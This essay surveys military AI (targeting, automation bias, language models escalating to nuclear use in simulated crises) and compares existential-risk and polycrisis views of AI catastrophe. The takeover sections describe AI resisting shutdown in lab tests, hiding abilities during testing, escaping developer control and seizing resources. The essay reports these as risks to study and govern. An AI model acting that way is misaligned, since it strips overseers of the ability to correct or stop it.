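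Here AI clearly sped up a war that governments had already started. An army that saves three hours finding a target could spend one of them checking it, so faster targeting doesn't have to lead to hasty decisions. But the number of targets in Iran suggests that commanders used much of the saved time to carry out more attacks.

Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows how much the effects of military AI depend on the rules people set. Its Gospel and Lavender systems have recommended targets and searched large databases of suspected fighters. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike Lavender recommended. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, a stricter confidence threshold could have changed the results without changing the software. Ukraine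 uses systems such as Delta to combine battlefield data and recommend actions.

Most military systems of this kind are still in development, and armies reveal little about the errors these systems make. The available accounts are therefore better evidence that AI speeds up attacks than of how often it picks the wrong target.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues tested it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

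This is encouraging, but taking the survey was very different from real command. The cadets were students who completed it in about 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. An exhausted officer who believes that missiles are on their way might behave differently. Military training also may not have caused the difference, since the academy may attract people who already think carefully about such decisions.

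More accurate systems may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is plausible, because few people will check a system's thousandth answer if the first 999 were right.

Trusting a computer too little can also kill. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Keeping people in charge therefore does not guarantee that warnings will be read correctly. An assessment that counts only the danger of trusting AI too much will overstate the safety that human control provides.

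### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three language models as leaders of imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games against each other. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant mainly for the battlefield. Nuclear threats and strikes made the other side de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

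Deadlines had a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem much more cautious than it was.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much less alarming results from eight models. They asked the models separate questions about 151 situations instead of running a game. About half of the situations concerned escalation in a crisis, and in those a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

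Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, or about 31 choices per game. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹), which is still only half of Payne's figure.

The rules of the game may explain much of the rest. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players describe their moves freely, whereas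 Payne gave his players a list of moves. League and Dawson don't claim to know which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

The inconsistency of the advice may be a bigger practical problem than how aggressive it is on average. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An adviser who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be completely different.

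The models also recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. Even so, testing the advice a model gives one country reveals little about the advice it would give another.

### Games and real command

Simulations give researchers evidence about situations they could never create in real life, but they differ greatly from real command. A real leader has advisers, allies, a way to contact others directly, and good reason to be afraid. Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues offered no option to ask for more information or speak privately to the other side, which are among the first things a sensible government would do.

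Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that wargames are valuable because human players bring their professional knowledge and attitudes to risk. A game between two models mostly shows how those models behave. *Human vs. Machine* compared models with people directly, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China played by 107 national security experts and, separately, by language models in their place. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

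This comparison is useful, but a real danger would probably involve officers and AI working together, and the officers might reject aggressive advice or accept it because it sounded confident and arrived first. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) had NATO defence attachés play five turns against an AI acting as Russia. Specialists on Russia then judged how realistic the AI's behaviour was. This design can test whether AI makes a convincing opponent for training, but not whether officers who take advice from AI are more likely to start a war.

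Another problem for outsiders is that the systems that matter most are secret. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues that wargames are still worth running and gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game helped move American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, so a wargame can reveal a dangerous assumption even if it does not predict what will happen.

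### Warnings, races and nuclear weapons

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These promises cover the decision itself. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still base her decision on satellite data that AI had filtered, its estimate of the chance of an attack and its list of options.

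Kahn and colleagues include nuclear command and control among the areas where militaries are developing or using AI, without describing particular systems. It is clear how AI could misread a warning, but no public data show how often it would raise a false alarm or whether it would do so more often than older equipment.

Payne's simulation provides some evidence about what could follow. His program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one and showed it to the rival without indicating that it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86 per cent of games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars by turning smaller nuclear moves into full attacks. Because the program imposed the accidents, their frequency doesn't indicate how common such mistakes would be in reality.

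The evidence on racing is also incomplete. Kahn and colleagues report that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. These rivals are adopting the technology at the same time, but each might have done so without the others, to save money and staff. Payne cites survey experiments which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. If leaders believe this, they have a reason to give machines more authority, even though doing so would make an accident harder to stop.

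### A forged order during a border crisis

The two pathways could combine in a crisis like the following hypothetical one. Countries A and B are neighbours with nuclear weapons. A gas explosion at a border barracks kills 40 of A's soldiers. Within 20 minutes, a fake recording of a general from B ordering an attack on the barracks is circulating. A criminal group made it with AI. Software that summarizes intelligence for A's commanders includes the recording and rates a second attack as likely. A's president thinks she has half an hour to protect her missiles, so she puts them on alert. B's satellites detect this, and B prepares its own missiles.

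The first step is well established, since the Biden robocall showed that a consultant could get a famous voice imitated. The next step, distribution, is easier than it was in the 2024 elections, and its cost hardly matters, because the forger needs to reach only a few dozen officials or the software they use, rather than millions of voters.

The short time available also helps the forger. In an election campaign, journalists and rival candidates may have days to expose a fake. In a military crisis, experts might not prove the recording false until an hour after the missiles had moved. AI's persuasive effect faded over months in the experiments, which is too slow to help when the decision takes half an hour. The reassuring evidence from elections therefore doesn't apply to a military crisis, where even a poor forgery could succeed.

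It is much less certain whether the officials would believe the recording. The West Point experiment comes closest to testing this, and its results were encouraging, but the cadets weren't dealing with forged evidence. Doubt could also do harm if B released a genuine video of its general at a wedding when he was supposedly giving the order, and A dismissed it as another fake. This is plausible given the finding that people often mistake real photos for AI-generated ones.

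If the president's staff then asked a language model what to do, they might get different advice depending on which of several answers they happened to read. B's reaction resembles the accidents in Payne's games, because B can see that the missiles have moved but doesn't know that a forgery is the reason. However, the players in those games were AI models, and human leaders might call each other. This evidence doesn't show how likely such a crisis is to end in war.

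As with a deepfake made just before an election, AI is an amplifier here and possibly an accelerant, but not an independent threat. It is an accelerant if the intelligence software passes the recording on before anyone checks it. The two governments could reduce the danger in advance by keeping a direct line open and requiring a second source before a recording could justify an alert.

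## Polycrisis and existential risk as two views of advanced AI

In a crisis like the one between the two nuclear neighbours, a forged recording is dangerous mainly because tensions are already high. People who study polycrisis expect a global catastrophe to happen in roughly this way, through several failures that make each other worse. Many people who study existential risk worry more about an AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe even in a calm world. Both groups could be right, since these are different routes to disaster. Which route deserves more attention depends largely on how capable AI becomes compared with the defences against it.

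### Capable AI with the wrong aims

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes the usual argument for treating AI as an existential risk, which owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It has roughly five steps:

1. People build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, so this AI could have almost any goal (the "orthogonality thesis").
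3. Almost any goal gives the AI reasons to keep itself running and to acquire resources ("instrumental convergence").
4. The AI gains power faster than people can take it back.
5. If its goal conflicts with human interests, people die out or permanently lose control of their future.

In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes over computers to make better plans, then uses them to take over factories and power stations. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. No step requires a war, a recession or a distrustful public, so preventing those wouldn't remove the danger. On this view, AI needs its own research and rules.

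Some of the steps need much more evidence than others. AI could have almost any goal, but that doesn't show that developers are likely to give it a harmful one. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken instructions in order to avoid being shut down. This supports the claim about self-preservation, but seizing a power station is far more extreme than resisting shutdown in a test. And if engineers noticed the takeover of the first factory and cut the power, the result would be only an expensive accident.

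### Many failures at once

The polycrisis argument starts from the world AI enters. Put together from the work of the Cascade Institute and others, it also has about five steps:

1. The world's economy, politics and infrastructure depend closely on one another.
2. The harm from a shock depends on how fragile these systems are, as well as on the size of the shock.
3. AI can make several systems more fragile, and it can also cause shocks.
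4. Failures that people could handle one at a time may overwhelm them together.
5. A catastrophe is therefore more likely to come from several interacting failures than from one AI system.

On the polycrisis view, researchers should study AI together with the banks, armies and governments that use it. The early steps of the argument have better evidence than its conclusion, since the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic both spread through connected systems. The conclusion is that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe through failures across these systems than through a single uncontrollable AI system. The earlier steps don't show this, because the fact that connected systems can fail together doesn't make a single uncontrollable AI system any less likely.

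### Kasirzadeh's slow route to collapse

Kasirzadeh thinks AI could cause an existential catastrophe in two ways. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each do little harm but together can change the climate irreversibly.

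Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Forgeries have made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because AI monitors them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response because each is busy with its own crisis, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

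This closely resembles the Cascade Institute's model, in which a trigger follows years of stress, except that the world never recovers. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its chance to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly affect all the others, as COVID-19 did. Her reply explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent.

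She also answers the objection that so many interacting harms are too complicated to predict, arguing that the complexity is a reason to monitor them and simulate how they combine. This is sensible, but she gives no threshold at which society would become dangerously fragile, so it would be hard to tell how close the world was to it. Small disruptions can also prompt repairs. A country that strengthens its grid after every blackout could end up safer than if it had had no blackouts. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but her scenario depends on the damage outpacing them.

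*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that the harms of present AI could worsen other existential risks. For example, false information could raise the risk of nuclear war by making it harder for two governments to trust each other. This claim is easier to defend because it does not require AI to be the main cause of a collapse.

### Gradual disempowerment

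*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe with no single disastrous event. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, there is less incentive to give people what they want.

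In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. People can therefore influence what companies produce, as customers and as employees. If companies replace most workers with AI, people lose wages and the power to strike. More of the economy could then serve AI systems and the companies that run them, for example by building more data centres.

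A similar change could happen in government. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and spending. A general strike would soon leave it short of money. If AI companies paid that 80 per cent instead, the government could withstand the same strike for much longer. It could also use AI to watch protesters, and it would need fewer police officers, who might refuse an order to shoot.

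Culture could change too if AI produces most of what people read and watch. Harmful ideas have so far needed people to spread them, which has limited the damage. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas even if hardly anyone benefited.

Kulveit and colleagues give two main reasons why people might be unable to take their tasks back. The first is that a company or country that insists on human workers may lose to competitors that don't. The second is that a solution in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if the government gives everyone an income to replace lost wages, people become dependent on it for money just as it stops needing them.

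People might lose their influence but stay comfortable, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford food or land because AI systems outbid them. The paper counts a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards don't fall. Some readers may disagree, depending on how much they value control over the future compared with comfort.

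### Would people let it happen?

Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then found new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines took over narrow tasks, while AI could eventually do almost any mental work, including any new jobs that appear. Their argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If people remained essential to even a few important tasks, they would keep some bargaining power.

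Another possible answer is that people could live on their shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is a useful warning, although the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more serious objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He says their scenarios include only changes that reinforce the danger and show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, workers might strike, voters might elect a party that bans AI from certain jobs, and countries might take very different paths. The historian of technology Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door, which people can choose not to walk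 through.

Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what happens. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe that it is failing. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major conflict before such AI exists. Opposition might therefore prevent a gradual loss of human influence, but it could also cause a different disaster.

This objection is convincing if gradual disempowerment is a forecast, but weaker if it is a warning about what happens if nobody resists. Kulveit and colleagues say people can still intervene. They suggest taxing AI's earnings, requiring human oversight of important decisions and building faster, more representative democratic processes. But they think competition would weaken many of these measures, and they admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

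Their argument is easier to test than most accounts of existential risk. They propose tracking workers' share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of laws. If AI took over much more office work while workers' share of income stayed near 60 per cent for many years, the economic part of the argument would look much weaker. If the share fell steadily and voters couldn't get their governments to respond, it would look stronger.

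### Four parts of a catastrophe

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two fields. As a rough guide, they count the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or over 800 million people, as a global catastrophe. They divide the sources of such a catastrophe into four parts. The AI examples in the table are illustrative.

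| Part | Meaning | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An event or process that could directly lead to catastrophe | An AI agent attacks power grids |
| Vulnerability | A feature of society that makes the damage worse | Most grids use the same AI software |
| Amplification | The damage grows far beyond the direct impact | Blackouts stop food deliveries and cause riots |
| Latent risk | A present change that becomes dangerous only in some future conditions | After a collapse, nobody knows how to run a grid without AI |

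The researchers name three trends that make the world more vulnerable: closer connections, less variety and greater reliance on complex technology. They borrow a thought experiment in which someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all fall at once. AI could contribute to all three trends if thousands of organizations connected their work through a few similar models.

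The concept of latent risk also fills part of the gap in Kasirzadeh's reply about recovery. The survivors of a collapse might struggle to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the easily accessible coal and oil, though they could salvage metal from ruined cities. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that any reasoning about such a world is speculative.

In one paper, 12 researchers think the fields of existential risk and polycrisis could learn from each other. They say existential-risk researchers often list hazards, such as asteroids and AI, as though each hazard were the whole risk, and neglect the society it hits. This criticism comes from inside the field, since nine of the 12 work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They say polycrisis researchers have studied how harm spreads but have said little about the very worst outcomes, or about hazards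 other than climate change. That second description is fair to the Cascade Institute's 2024 article on polycrisis, which barely mentions AI.

The framework is better for finding neglected problems than for deciding which is largest. It has no probabilities, and the paper says it isn't a complete causal model. The paper also concedes that talk of a "global system" can obscure who is responsible. For instance, a handful of people at one company would make the decision to release a dangerous AI model.

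### How the International AI Safety Report divides the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) divides risks by how the harm begins. The table's last column gives AI's most likely role.

| Category | How the harm begins | Risks covered | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to cause harm | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Amplifier or accelerant |
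| Malfunctions | AI fails or acts outside its intended limits | Unreliable systems, loss of control | Independent threat |
| Systemic risks | Widespread use of AI harms society | Effects on jobs and human autonomy | Amplifier or accelerant |

The existential-risk argument fits mainly under malfunctions. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the report describes wide disagreement about loss of control, which some experts consider implausible. Evidence on the systemic risks is also mixed. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, early signs suggest that total employment may not be falling, while demand for entry-level creative workers is. The report also covers early findings that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking.

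"Systemic" has a broader meaning here than in finance, because the harm doesn't have to spread from one failure to another. Gradual disempowerment is hard to categorize because people lose control through a process that begins with ordinary use and doesn't require any AI system to malfunction. An accident can also belong to more than one category. For example, a malfunctioning AI agent might shut down a hospital's computers, and patients might die because the staff, after years of depending on those computers, no longer know how to work without them.

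### What each side thinks the other misses

Someone worried about existential risk may object that the polycrisis view draws attention away from AI by treating it as one risk among many. A list of 14 stresses or 33 risks leaves little space for the loss of human control, and a diagram of links between risks can omit it entirely. The World Economic Forum's 2026 report, for example, discusses loss of control only briefly. The remedies may also fail to address the danger, because reducing inequality and political tension wouldn't change an AI system's goals.

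Polycrisis researchers can reply that their approach allows them to study AI as a hazard in its own right, as Arnscheidt and colleagues do. This reply defends the approach, but assessments that use it still need a separate account of loss of control and what would cause it.

Polycrisis researchers object that existential-risk research neglects society's vulnerability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system escapes its developers' control and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance that society fails to contain it. The risk of catastrophe is then 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2). Halving either probability halves the risk, so improving society's defences can reduce it as much as making AI safer.

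People who expect a decisive catastrophe can reply that a superintelligent system would find a way past any defence. The probability that an escape leads to catastrophe would then be close to 100 per cent whatever society did, and the only way to reduce the risk would be to prevent the escape. But the first AI systems to escape might be much less capable than that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused a serious incident but did not threaten humanity. The damage such systems do depends heavily on how good the target's security is and how quickly someone notices the attack.

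If AI's abilities grow slowly, there may be many incidents of this kind, and each gives people a chance to improve their defences. Very fast growth may leave few such warnings. The speed of AI progress is therefore one of the main factors in deciding which view is more useful.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of existential-risk research also say it draws attention away from harms AI is causing now. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said it couldn't rule out catastrophe, but that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The article adds that neither existential risk nor the usual list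 of present harms adequately describes what AI could do to poorer countries.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the distraction argument into two claims. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The first claim may get the cause wrong, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of existential risk. The second doesn't necessarily hold, because more money and publicity for AI could also lead more people to study its present harms.

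Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public views of AI. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do.

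As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The third and largest experiment showed no such effect. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones and rated the potential impact of both about the same.

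This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments leave open whether talk of existential risk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulation, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Although a person can worry about both kinds of risk at once, a parliamentary committee that uses its only hearing of the month to discuss extinction has no hearing left that month for biased hiring software.

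The *International AI Safety Report* shows how hard it is to identify distraction in an institution. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, and said that other work, including the UN scientific panel's, would complement their report. This is only a division of labour if others cover the dropped subjects equally well; otherwise, present harms have lost attention. Researchers could learn more about distraction by following grants, hearings and regulators' staff over several years than by showing people more headlines.

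### Whom to regulate and what to watch

The two views lead to different work for governments. Suppose several banks want to use a new AI model to approve loans. An official worried about existential risk would first ask the company that made the model whether the model can copy itself, hide its abilities during tests or resist a shutdown. An official worried about polycrisis would ask the banks how many of them use the same model and check whether their staff could approve loans without it for a week.

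| | AI as a separate danger | AI as part of connected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to regulate | The few developers of the most capable models | Banks, hospitals, armies and other users, and their shared suppliers |
| What to monitor | Dangerous abilities, goals and computing power | Dependence on AI, loss of skills and time to recover |
| What to rehearse | Shutting down a model and finding its copies | Running essential services without AI |
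| When to act | Mostly before release | Mostly after release |

Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to that for nuclear weapons, and many regulators for accumulative risks, who watch different parts of society and share what they find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise finds that much of the work against gradual loss of control has to happen after release, because no single AI system causes it. For example, a developer can't learn from testing its own model how many jobs other companies' models will replace.

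Kasirzadeh also argues that researchers should give equal attention to the two kinds of risk. A sensible budget depends on how much the next dollar would reduce each risk, so the existence of two routes to catastrophe doesn't justify an equal split.

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend, and the chance of a decisive catastrophe is 1 per cent and of an accumulative one 3 per cent. Spending $50 million on testing AI models lowers the total risk by 0.2 percentage points. Spending the same amount on backups for banks, grids and hospitals lowers it by 0.1 points if the backups work well and 0.04 if they work badly. A second $50 million on either programme lowers the risk by only a quarter as much as the first.

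| How the government spends $100 million | Reduction if backups work well | Reduction if backups work badly |
|---|---|---|
| All on testing | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| Half on each | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| All on backups | 0.125 points | 0.05 points |

In this example, the accumulative risk is three times as large, yet spending everything on it is the worst choice in both columns. The best choice depends on how well the backups work, which officials can partly find out through exercises. Backups would also help in storms and ordinary power cuts, whatever one's view of AI, but the calculation leaves this benefit out. Real budgets are harder to set because nobody knows the probabilities, and RAND thought the evidence on AI was too thin to estimate them.

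### Measures that both views support

Reporting AI incidents makes sense on either view, because the reports can reveal both models that disobey their developers and services that have become too dependent on a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with records up to August 2026, to compare incidents that harm people's rights, physical safety and economic assets. The monitor's records could serve both groups of researchers if each record described the AI's behaviour as well as the damage.

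Protection against biological weapons is another example. A group of international experts warned in April 2026 that AI was reducing the expertise needed to misuse biology, according to the same report. Faster vaccines and better disease monitoring would help whether the next dangerous virus came from a person, an AI system or nature.

Research can also cover both views. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the study of both AI's effects on society and loss of control in risk assessment. Computing power may also be a useful point of control for both views. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention it as a place where a small intervention could have a large effect, and officials worried about superintelligence could track it to find out who is training the most capable models.

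The two views conflict on other measures. Three AI developers are easier to supervise than 300, so someone worried about existential risk may prefer a small industry. But if only three companies supply everyone, one fault can affect a third of the world's users or more. Governments could perhaps supervise the few most capable models strictly while encouraging banks and hospitals to use a variety of smaller ones for routine work. Strict supervision also has a danger that fits a concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues, because it gives more power to governments that may depend less and less on their citizens.

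The ability to switch AI off is probably the most valuable measure shared by the polycrisis and existential risk views. A developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, and the developer's customers must be able to manage without it. If thousands of hospitals can't treat patients without the model, the developer may hesitate to withdraw it even after it starts to behave dangerously. Hospitals that practise working without AI for a day therefore make it a little easier to stop a system that has escaped control.
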